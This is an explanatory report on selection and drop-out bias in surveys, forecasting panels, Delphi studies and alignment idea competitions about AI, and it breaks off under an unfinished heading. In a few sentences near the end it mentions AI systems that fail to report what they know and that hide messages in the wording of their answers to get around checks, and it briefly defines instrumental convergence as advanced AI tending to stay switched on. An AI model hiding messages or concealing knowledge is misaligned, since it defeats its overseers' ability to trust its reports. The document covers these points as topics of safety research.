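The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts, in its criticism of the survey, gives 4%, counting only the people whose answers the team analysed. Both figures are correct, but comparing the 4% with AI Impacts' own 15% would be unfair, because the 15% includes people who did not finish and leaves out addresses that bounced. Under the same rule for both surveys, as in the table, AI Impacts' response rate was between 1.8 and 3.2 times as high as UCL's.

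The UCL survey lost many more people after they had started. Thirty per cent of those who started did not finish, and the analysis also left out 1,058 finished questionnaires from people who had not clicked "yes" on the consent form. Too many people are missing for the percentile argument used to defend the 2023 AI Impacts median to apply here. AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team reports no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias.

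O'Donovan and colleagues object to what AI Impacts asked. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they could see the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They also point out that the organisation behind the questions focuses on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Checking who responded can't answer these objections.

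### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

The UCL survey's best-known result is that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. That figure is a share of people, while the AI Impacts median of 5% is a probability, so comparing them can't show that either sample is badly skewed.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). With answers spread across so many categories, the 3% for existential risk is small but not extraordinary. Worries about keeping AI under human control had a separate category (4.0%), and some readers might count part of that as existential risk too.

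Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction. Three name extinction as their biggest worry, and the other 97 name something they consider nearly certain, such as a flood of fake news. The AI Impacts question would give a median of 5%, while only 3% would name extinction in answer to the UCL question, even though the same people answered both.

The AI Impacts data support the reading that the two groups give more similar answers when the questions are more alike. The 2023 survey also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh in the survey's ordering.

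This evidence does not prove that either sample is representative. The 3% figure comes from 3,718 people, who are just under half of those who started the survey and 3.7% of those invited. People worried about extinction may have been more or less likely to finish, and the UCL team could not tell. Asking both samples the same question would show how far they differ.

### Small surveys and personal networks

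Surveys with a few dozen or a hundred respondents also depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. There is no register of experts on AI safety or AI governance, so organisers usually find participants through publications, their own contacts and recommendations. A 2024 survey got 76 responses from 303 invited experts. Its 25% response rate is well above AI Impacts' 15%, but does not show whom the organisers left off the list. O'Brien and colleagues' list, for example, was unlikely to include people who do not publish, and Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks.

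People who move in the same circles tend to share ideas, so it matters which networks an organiser recruits from. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Whatever the cause of that link, an organiser who recruits people who know the vocabulary of AI safety will probably get a more worried group than one who recruits at a general computer science conference.

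A random sample of 111 people would give the 78% a margin of error of about 8 points either way. No margin of error can be calculated for a group recruited through contacts, because that requires knowing each person's chance of being invited, and people outside the network had no chance.

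## What happens when members leave a forecasting panel?

A forecasting panel questions the same people repeatedly, so a change in its answers is easier to interpret than a difference between two separate surveys. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started what it describes as the first continuous panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Members receive five or six questions roughly once a month. The institute plans to continue for at least three years, so it needs people to stay as well as join.

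### Who joined LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute recruited experts from four fields. The institute drew names from highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models, staff of well-funded AI companies and think-tank researchers. When too few people joined, it added names until the list reached 4,013.

| Field | People on the list | Finished at least one survey | Share |
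|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The institute also asked people to recommend two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which is a sensible precaution against recruiting a circle of friends. This led to 172 more invitations. 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves, and most of the 59 who are not in the table probably came through recommendations.

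Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, who earn half as much as the experts. Its other members are about 1,400 members of the American public, who earn $8 per survey.

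The people who accepted differed from those on the institute's original invitation list in two ways that could matter:

| Characteristic | Invited | Answered wave 1 | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Murphy and colleagues defined ties to the movement broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or whose employer has received funding linked to it. By these figures, invited people with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as those without. People at top labs were about 0.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else. Pay may partly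 explain this, since $167 means less to an engineer at a leading AI company than to a researcher at a think tank.

### What weighting changed

The institute weighted the answers to match the invitation list on characteristics including lab employment and ties to Effective Altruism. Lab employees' answers then counted about twice as much as they would have without weighting, and those of people with ties to Effective Altruism less than half as much.

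Reweighting the answers hardly changed the forecasts. For each forecast, Murphy and colleagues divided the change in the median by the standard deviation of the experts' answers. The typical change was zero in all three waves, most changes were below 0.1, and the largest was 0.38. A median often stays on the same round number when the weights change, so this test is not very sensitive. But experts from different fields also gave similar forecasts, which suggests that the mix of experts mattered little.

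The covariance formula explains how a panel can have twice its share of Effective Altruists and still give nearly the same medians. Ties to the movement strongly affected who took part, but they seem to have had little connection with forecasts about electricity use or AI at work, the typical topics in those waves.

Weighting had little effect in waves 1 to 3, but it may matter more for questions about catastrophe, where Effective Altruists are more likely to stand out than on questions about electricity. In wave 9, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert forecast was 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

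### Who left

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by 23% from wave 1 to wave 2 and by 4% from wave 2 to wave 3, but these percentages seem to describe the whole panel, including the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 339 experts completed at least one of the three waves, so the number of experts can have fallen by at most 18% from wave 1 to wave 2.

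The figures for wave 3 support the same conclusion. Based on the losses Murphy and colleagues give for each group, the panel lost 14 of its 277 experts (5%) and 55 of its 1,357 participants overall (4%).

If many people join a panel, discover how much work it is and stop, one would expect a large loss after the first survey and small losses after later ones. The people who remain are mostly those willing to do the work.

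People from the AI industry were the least likely to join the panel and, once on it, the least likely to answer in wave 2. Of the 76 industry experts who took part in the first three waves, 57 (75%) completed wave 2, compared with 60 of the 68 economists (88%). Several panel members also skip questions because they have inside information, so some of the people who know most about unreleased AI systems are missing from the questions where their knowledge would help.

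Later losses are harder to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which summarizes wave 10 (ended July 2026), gives no completion count, and neither does the institute's summary of wave 9. The best evidence comes from wave 8, in April and May 2026, when 264 of the experts and superforecasters who had completed wave 1 answered again. At most 399 had completed wave 1, so at least 66% were still answering nine months later, which is good retention for a survey that takes most of an hour.

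### Comparing the same people

Comparing the averages of two waves can show a change in opinion that never happened. Suppose 100 experts answer in wave 1. Eighty of them score AI's future impact at 8 and twenty score it at 7, so the average is 7.8. If the twenty then leave and nobody changes their mind, the wave 2 average is 8.0.

A matched comparison avoids this by using only people who answered both times. In the example, the eighty who stayed averaged 8.0 in both waves, so the change is correctly zero. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), was an early attempt to do this with AI researchers. The team contacted people who had answered in 2016 and found that forecasts of human-level machine intelligence had stayed stable.

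LEAP's first repeated question asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the matched results:

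| Group | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

People who left cannot have caused these increases, because neither column includes their answers. The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%.

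The experts who left may not have changed their minds in the same way. At most 60 of the 264 people were superforecasters, so at least 204 of the no more than 339 experts in wave 1 stayed. In the worst case, then, 40% left. For the average of all the original experts not to have risen, those who left would have had to lower their scores by 0.3 points while those who stayed raised theirs by 0.2. This is possible, but only if people left for reasons closely tied to how their views were changing. A smaller rise among those who left seems more likely, since people who lose interest in AI forecasting may also follow AI news less closely.

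A matched comparison cannot correct a bias in the starting level either. If the experts who joined were more impressed by AI than those who declined, both 7.86 and 8.06 are too high. The difference between them may still be about right, because a constant bias cancels out when one wave is subtracted from another. Reinhart and Tibshirani made this argument in defence of the Facebook vaccine survey.

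Taking part can also change people, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Members can compare their forecasts with the rest of the panel's, and some may move towards the group. They also spend most of an hour every month thinking about the future of AI, which few of their colleagues do. Following the same people over time does not remove this effect.

Finally, some of the movement is noise. In the matched group, 15% raised their score by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point, so the average rise is small because many larger changes cancel out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeating questions may help to separate genuine updating from noise. That requires at least three answers from each person, because two cannot show whether a change lasts.

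### A tournament that lost half its experts

The gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, from 0.36 points to 0.17, without any organised debate. An earlier project by the institute that runs LEAP tried to narrow such a gap through debate and failed.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Eighty were experts, including 32 on AI, and the rest were superforecasters. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and made forecasts on many shorter-term questions. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

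The experts had largely selected themselves. The institute contacted organisations and advertised on blogs and Twitter, then chose the most qualified of several hundred people who expressed interest. About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The experts gave much higher probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 than the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%. After months of discussion that ran to millions of words, the two groups had not converged.

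During those months 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. If those rates apply to everyone who started, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained, and the experts' share of participants fell from nearly half to about a third.

Losses on that scale can hide persuasion. In a hypothetical panel of nine experts, four put the risk at 1%, one at 3% and four at 5%, so the median is 3%. The four least worried then leave, and debate persuades each of the other five to cut their estimate by two points. The estimates are now one of 1% and four of 3%, so the median is still 3%, even though every remaining expert moved towards the superforecasters. Comparing the same five experts before and after would show their median falling from 5% to 3%. If the most worried experts had left instead, the two groups' medians could have moved closer together without anyone changing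 their mind.

No public evidence shows which experts left, so the example shows only what could have happened. One online commenter suggested that the experts who agreed to take part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and might also be readier to accept arguments for extinction risk. A four-month tournament is a strange commitment for a working scientist, though a familiar hobby for a superforecaster.

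People can also stay in a tournament but stop trying, which drop-out figures miss. One participant recalled that people had already been working for months when the experts and superforecasters exchanged views, and that posting on the forum was no longer required, as it had been in the earlier team stage. Another engaged less than they had wanted to because the work was demanding and their motivation was fading. A third sometimes found the tournament a drag but kept going because they felt committed, supported forecasting and wanted the money. These participants volunteered their comments later, so they are probably among the more engaged.

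The tournament is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that experts and superforecasters cannot persuade each other, because the decisive conversation took place when half of the experts had left or were about to, and some of the others were tired. But fading effort is unlikely to be the main reason they failed to persuade each other. The participant who described the late exchange thought other causes were stronger, such as loyalty to one's own team. The organisers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a question is so distant that nobody will ever prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years, a pattern that tiredness alone would not produce.

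### Representative but wrong

Even a panel that nobody refused to join or left could make bad forecasts. Its error has two parts:

panel's forecast − outcome = (panel's forecast − field's forecast) + (field's forecast − outcome)

The part in the first brackets is selection bias, the only part that recruitment, weighting and matched comparisons can reduce. The rest is the error of the field as a whole, and a perfectly representative panel would make the same error.

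LEAP's early forecasts give an idea of how large the field's mistake can be. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of them with events in October 2026. Most of the outcomes below come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
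| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | Experts 10% likely | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

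FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a doctoral student days. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics questions, and only one had been solved when the panel made its forecast. The hours in the third row are the time a human expert would need for the task, as measured by the research group METR. The panel made that forecast in wave 8, and METR published the new figure before the survey closed.

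Todd chose which forecasts to examine, so his comparison does not cover all of the panel's forecasts. He reports that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. He also underestimated AI himself, predicting 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Some low forecasts for the Millennium problems reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, rather than doubts about AI. Formal validation of the September solution could take several years. Still, the forecasts that missed on AI's abilities and revenue were all too low.

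Selection bias probably doesn't explain why LEAP's experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. If half of the field had expected this, those people would have been only 30% as likely to take part as everyone else, a stronger skew than Murphy and colleagues found for staff of top labs. Even then, the field's median forecast for 2030 would have been only 90%, a score AI passed more than four years before that date.

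Averaging many forecasts usually improves accuracy because individual errors cancel out, but only if the errors differ. When nearly everyone underestimates progress, a larger or more balanced panel reaches the same low estimate with more confidence.

Making a panel more accurate could make it less representative. In Todd's account, the leaders of AI companies forecast most accurately and were only slightly too optimistic. A panel that matched the invitation list would have 18% of its members from top labs, and their forecasts would hardly move its median. An organiser who wants the best forecast would do better to give more weight to people with good track records, whatever their share of the field. Murphy and colleagues plan to identify LEAP's most accurate members as questions resolve and to study whether short-term accuracy is associated with particular long-term views.

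According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have known answers. The institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on those questions, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. The question about extinction is among the 134 still open, and this track record gives an organiser no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

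## Do the people who rate ideas differ from the people who proposed them?

Members of a forecasting panel mostly answer questions that the organisers wrote. A Delphi study can also ask its participants to propose ideas and then score the list. Drop-out in Delphi studies is probably the best-studied case of this kind, and most of the evidence comes from health research.

### How a Delphi study works

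A traditional Delphi study begins with an open question, such as which problems researchers should work on, and each participant answers alone. The organisers turn the answers into a list, merging duplicates. Participants then score every item, often from 1 to 9. Each participant receives the group's scores, usually next to their own, and scores the list again. After two or three rounds of scoring, the organisers report the items on which the group agreed. In health research, agreement commonly means that at least 70% of raters score an item 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% score it 1 to 3.

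Participants do not know who gave which score, so they have less reason to defer to a senior or loud colleague. Organisers hope that participants' views will converge because they learn from each other's answers.

Many studies skip the open round. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, reviewed 15 medical Delphi studies and found that most had not started with an open question. They recommend asking one, so that researchers do not impose their own views on the participants. Saeri and colleagues also worked from an existing list, taking their 24 AI risks from a review that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. In effect, the people who wrote those frameworks proposed the risks.

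Medical researchers often use Delphi studies to agree on a core outcome set, a standard list of results that every trial of treatments for a disease should measure. By the end of 2014 they had published 227 such sets, developed using a variety of methods, according to *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017). Delphi software typically stores each participant's scores under a personal code, so the organisers still have the scores of anyone who leaves after scoring the list once.

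The arithmetic of drop-out and the methods for detecting it apply to AI, but the findings may not. Doctors and parents of sick babies are easier to identify than AI experts, and opinion on AI is probably more divided than opinion on what a medical trial should measure, which gives dissenters more reason to leave.

### The false-consensus problem

Sinha and colleagues warn that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out of a Delphi study, so that the final round overstates how much the group agreed. They suggest telling participants this at the start, to encourage dissenters to stay.

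Suppose 30 people rate an item and 18 of them (60%) call it critical, short of the 70% required for consensus. Six of the 12 dissenters and two of the 18 supporters then drop out. In the next round, 16 of the remaining 22 (73%) call the item critical, so the organisers report a consensus even though nobody has changed their mind.

The warning is plausible, and later studies have taken it seriously. But Sinha and colleagues say only that dissenters "may be more likely" to leave, and cite no study showing that they are.

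Growing agreement is hard to interpret because people may be learning from the group or merely conforming to it, or organisers may have rewritten the items. Bruns, Benjamin and colleagues (2021), in *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, asked American administrators, consultants and other specialists to judge standards for treating young people with serious emotional disorders at home. In the first round, 64% accepted the wording of a standard that required an expert to review each family's care plan. Many objected that programmes could not afford an outside reviewer, so the team dropped the preference for one, and 89% accepted the new text in the second round.

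The rewriting probably explains most of the increase in the acceptance rate, but only 38 of the 74 first-round raters returned. About 35 people accepted the original wording and about 33 accepted the new one, so in principle the whole increase could have come from objectors dropping out.

### Comparing leavers with stayers

The standard check is to compare the first-round scores of people who left with those of people who stayed. *Development of a core outcome set for congenital pulmonary airway malformations*, the plan for a study of a lung condition in children, sets out a thorough version in which the team will compare the two groups' median scores for every item, separately for each round and each type of participant, such as doctors or parents.

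Bruns and colleagues compared the people who rated ideas with the people who proposed them. Chaplin, Kirkham and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies*, while writing a guideline on how to report research into genes and drug response. *The Importance of Integration of Stakeholder Views in Core Outcome Set Development* also reports one, from work on hearing problems in children with cleft palate.

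| Study | Stayed | Left | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth treatment (Bruns and colleagues) | 38 | 36 | Significance tests on first-round ratings | No significant difference |
| Genes and drugs (Chaplin and colleagues) | 52 | 19 | Plots of each person's average score, judged by eye | Similar distributions |
| Cleft palate, after round one | 85 | 14 | Each person's average score | Leavers not extreme |
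| Cleft palate, after round two | 73 | 8 | Each person's average score | Leavers not extreme |

This is mildly reassuring, because at least one of the teams would probably have noticed if leavers had held very different views. But the checks could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Because Bruns and colleagues tested many standards, they limited false alarms by counting a difference as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than about once in a thousand times. If the 36 people who left had rated a standard half a standard deviation lower than the 38 who stayed, this test would have detected the difference only about one time in ten. Their departure would still have raised the panel's average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. On a 1-to-9 scale, where the standard deviation is typically two points, that is half a point, which is often enough to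 change the ranking.

With only a few leavers the comparison is weaker still. The plots in the study by Chaplin and colleagues compare five leavers with ten stayers among journal editors, and four leavers with eleven stayers among systematic review authors. However, small losses also change the results less. If the 14 people who left the cleft palate study after round one had scored an item a full standard deviation below the 85 who stayed, their departure would have moved the average by only 0.14 standard deviations. The check is therefore most needed in studies like that of Bruns and colleagues, where about half the panel left.

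Comparing average scores can also hide differences in which ideas people prefer. Suppose everyone who stays gives idea A 9 points and idea B 3, while everyone who leaves gives A 3 and B 9. Both groups average 6, so the plots would look identical even though the groups rank the ideas in opposite orders. Averages can show that leavers were harsher or more generous raters in general, but a ranking depends on which items they preferred. A better test for false consensus would measure how far each person's scores were from the group's median on each item, then check whether the people furthest away left more often.

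So there is little good evidence on whether dissenters leave Delphi studies or stay. Comparisons within a panel also cannot reveal agreement that existed from the start. In the first round, at least 91% of raters called each of the 79 original youth-treatment standards essential or optional, so the panel had few dissenters to lose. Bruns and colleagues attribute the high ratings partly to like-minded peers having nominated one another.

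### When one group leaves faster than another

Drop-out can change the mix of groups on a panel even when the leavers in each group think like the stayers. *National priority setting partnership using a Delphi consensus process* (Evans, Battersby and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise to choose questions for clinical trials in newborn care in Britain. First, 108 people submitted 265 questions, and a steering group removed duplicates and questions that were unclear or already answered. Then 144 people scored the remaining 164 questions, and 106 of those people completed all three rounds.

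| Group | Share of questions proposed | Share of first-round raters | Left before the end | Share of final raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and former patients | 11% | 9% | 53.9% | 6% |
| Nurses and allied professions | 14% | 29% | 47.5% | 21% |
| Doctors and researchers | 64% | 62% | 13.7% | 73% |

(The shares in the last column follow from the drop-out rates and are approximate. The other 11% of questions came from people outside these groups.)

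The 53.9% drop-out among parents and former patients is about seven people out of 13. That left about six of them scoring alongside some 77 doctors and researchers. The final ranking used the average score of all raters together, so each group counted in proportion to its size.

If parents score a question three points higher than everyone else, their drop-out alone lowers its average by about 0.1 points. The second-placed question finished only 0.07 points ahead of the fourth, and the questions in third to eighth place all lay within 0.12 points. Drop-out could therefore change the order near the top, but not the first place, which was won by 0.3 points. Evans and colleagues sensibly advise readers to treat the top questions as a group and pay less attention to exact positions. They also found that all the groups tended to favour the same questions, although parents and clinicians agreed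 less closely than the clinical groups did with one another.

Parents may have left because the questions were hard to score, rather than because they felt outnumbered. Each question named a type of patient, a treatment, an alternative and an outcome, and scoring it required medical knowledge. The team considered a separate exercise for parents, with plain-English summaries of the top questions. Its parent representative and a charity for newborn babies advised against this and suggested talking in depth with parents about fewer questions. Parents who gave up because the forms were hard distort the ranking as much as parents who left in protest, if their priorities were the same.

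Organisers who want the public to rate technical proposals on AI safety face the same difficulty. One way to keep raters is to shorten the list. Evans and colleagues cut theirs to the top 75 questions after round one and the top 50 after round two. The drawback is that later raters cannot restore a question that an earlier round removed.

### How many must return, and whom to invite

A common rule of thumb treats a Delphi round as sound if about 80% of the previous round's raters return, but this figure is a convention, and no single threshold can guarantee a sound result. Organisers care about retention because panels are small and qualified people can be scarce (Hsu and Sandford, 2007, *Minimizing Non-Response in The Delphi Process*).

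Suppose 80 of 100 raters return and 56 of them (70%) call an item critical. If none of the 20 who left would have called it critical, the true figure is 56%, and if all of them would have, it is 76%. An overall retention rate can also hide differences between groups. Evans and colleagues kept 74% of their raters, just short of the target, but they kept 86% of the doctors and researchers and 46% of the parents and former patients. Chaplin and colleagues kept 73% and lost raters fairly evenly across groups.

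Organisers also decide who may take part in later rounds. Chaplin and colleagues invited only people who had completed round one, as did Bruns and colleagues. Alostaz, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, plan to do the same in a study of physical restraint in intensive care. The plan for the lung-condition study is stricter. Anyone who misses a four-week deadline is excluded from all later rounds, unless too few people answer.

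Hunter, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, plan to invite everyone to the second round whether or not they answered the first, partly "to reduce the chance of false consensus". They will keep every item from round one on the list so that people who skipped that round can score everything. However, these newcomers will see the group's scores before giving any of their own, and may drift towards them.

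Hunter and colleagues also plan to select the final items three times: once using the people who answered round one, once using those who answered round two, and once using those who answered both. If the three selections match, the list does not depend much on which of these people took part. This is more useful than a significance test because it checks directly whether the final list changes.

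Sinha and colleagues also suggest sending a preliminary invitation and admitting to round one only those who reply. That should raise the reported retention rate, because people who rarely answer emails never enter the study. But the people lost at this stage haven't scored anything, so there are no scores to compare with those of the people who take part.

### Delphi studies on AI

*Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi study to decide which questions and methods AI forecasting researchers should prioritise. The team invited 32 experts, mostly with a background in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 answered an open questionnaire. The team condensed the answers into about 40 questions and 29 methods, and asked the 15 for comments. It then invited the same 15 to score each item from 1 to 5 for importance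 and feasibility, and 12 did.

The 80% return rate meets the rule of thumb, but the 12 people who responded are 38% of the experts invited. Many also left scores blank, so each question received 7 to 11 scores for importance and each method 2 to 9. For "statistical forecasting techniques", the published average and spread imply that its two raters scored its importance 2 and 5, so the average of 3.5 describes neither view. The blanks also make it hard to compare items that different people scored.

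The standard check, comparing the scores of people who left with everyone else's, is impossible here because participants scored the ideas only once, after proposing them in round one, and the three who left gave no scores. The same is true of any exercise with an idea stage and a single round of rating, which is a common design for exercises about AI. The organisers could still compare the ideas that leavers and stayers proposed, or ask leavers to score a few items.

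In a group this small, one missing proposer can affect the ranking, because people tend to rate their own ideas highly. Nine raters gave the question of how forecasts can help to identify and reduce risks an average importance of 4.04. One more score of 5 would have raised it to 4.14, above at least six other questions. If its proposer was among the three who left, the question lost the person most likely to rate it highly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that a low score does not make a question unimportant, since at least one expert thought it worth proposing.

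They could also have sent the list to the 17 experts who had ignored the open questionnaire. Scoring takes less effort than writing answers, so some might have replied.

*Governing rapid technological change*, a 2024 study of European AI policy, invited the same 203 contacts to both rounds, and seven people who had not answered the first round answered the second. The "63% returning" in its table of participants is the share of second-round respondents who had also answered the first. Only 55% of the first-round experts came back. The team saw no systematic difference between the answers of returning and new respondents, but this comparison does not show whether the ten people who dropped out were unusual. Drop-out is a smaller threat to this study's aims, however, because it was a "policy Delphi", which aims to map disagreements rather than reach a consensus.

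Some expert exercises on AI are so small that losing one person can noticeably change the result. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), only seven experts gave estimates for every task, and the organisers removed data from two who had misunderstood the question. With five people left, each accounts for a fifth of the average.

In the largest recent example, the study by Saeri and colleagues, about a fifth of the experts left before the end. The main text does not compare the first-round scores of the experts who left and the experts who finished. The study uses a strict definition of consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. At least 90% of raters must be within one point of the median, and more than 60% exactly on it.

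Even under this rule, one person dropping out can change the result when few people rate a risk. Suppose 34 experts rate a risk and 30 of them (88%) are within one point of the median, most of them exactly on it. The risk does not reach consensus. If one of the four outliers leaves, the share rises to 30 of 33 (91%), and the risk reaches consensus.

Whether this happened depends on how the team treated the scores of people who left. The number of raters the study reports for each risk matches the number of people, among all 272 entrants, who claimed expertise in it. If the final results include the leavers' earlier scores, drop-out did not remove their opinions, though they never had the chance to revise them. If not, fewer people produced the final ratings than the reported figures suggest. Saeri and colleagues put their data online, so other researchers could compare leavers with stayers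 for each risk.

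## How far do the results of alignment idea competitions depend on the judges?

In a Delphi study, the people who propose ideas usually score them too. In competitions for ideas on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, almost anyone may enter, but the organiser or a few people the organiser has picked choose the winners. The winners depend on who enters, who the judges are and which entries each judge reads.

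### Four competitions

| Competition | Entries | Prizes | Judges | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | The organiser | A strategy that survives every known counterexample |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | 7, plus 5 honourable mentions | Four in round one, three in round two | Progress on two set problems |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | 6 | Not named with the results | Arguments that could change the funder's views |
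| Automation of wisdom and philosophy, 2024 | 90 | 4, plus 10 runners-up | Four, after a fifth withdrew | Importance, good analysis or new ideas, clear writing, promise |

None of the organisers published scores with the results. Two organisers published the judges' comments on the winners, and one published its objections to the main types of proposal.

The first contest, run by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, had the most precise standard. It asked how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows, even when people cannot check. Suppose a thief steals a diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the security camera. An AI that knows this should say that the diamond is gone, although a person watching the screen would believe it was still there. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised at least $5,000 for any strategy that only a new counterexample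 could defeat.

Even this rule left room for judgement. Some proposals failed because the AI could hide messages in the wording of its answers. The organisers thought this loophole was always available, so they gave such proposals at most an honourable mention of $1,000. Proposals that closed the loophole and failed only to a more elaborate version of it won full prizes. The Alignment Research Center found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether the counterexample to another group of proposals was new. It also admitted that it had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes.

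The AI Alignment Awards had a looser standard. An early version of the rules gave half the marks for how well an entry addressed a core problem, and a quarter each for understanding the problem and for explaining the proposal's limits. The organisers later replaced that version, so the judges may not have used those weights. They published one judge's comment on each winning entry.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, ran a contest for essays on when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays "that influence our views". By that standard, an essay's success depends partly on what the judges already believe, because an argument cannot influence someone who already accepts it.

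### Who enters

An earlier competition, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research first appears. According to LessWrong, its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the first round a success, with far more entries than they had hoped for. One entrant later suggested that newcomers had tried once, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. The organisers thought the prize lacked prestige and that they had too little time to run it.

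Losing entrants matters less to a competition than losing respondents does to a survey, unless the best idea is lost with them. If one in ten potential entrants enters, and entry is unrelated to quality, there is a 90% chance that the judges never see the best idea.

More entries do not always bring more ideas. The Alignment Research Center was surprised by how many of the 197 proposals it received resembled one another, and most explored approaches it had already considered. Entrants may have found the obvious approaches, or the contest may have attracted people who thought like the organisers. The centre had also published its own attempts and its objections to them, which probably steered entrants towards similar ideas.

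Eligibility rules exclude a few more people. The centre would have paid $15,000 for proposals from Holden Karnofsky, but he sat on its board. In the AI Alignment Awards, one member of a winning team had advised the project, so the organisers shared the money among his three teammates. These rules protect a contest's reputation with little loss, since the ideas still became public.

### Which entries the judges read

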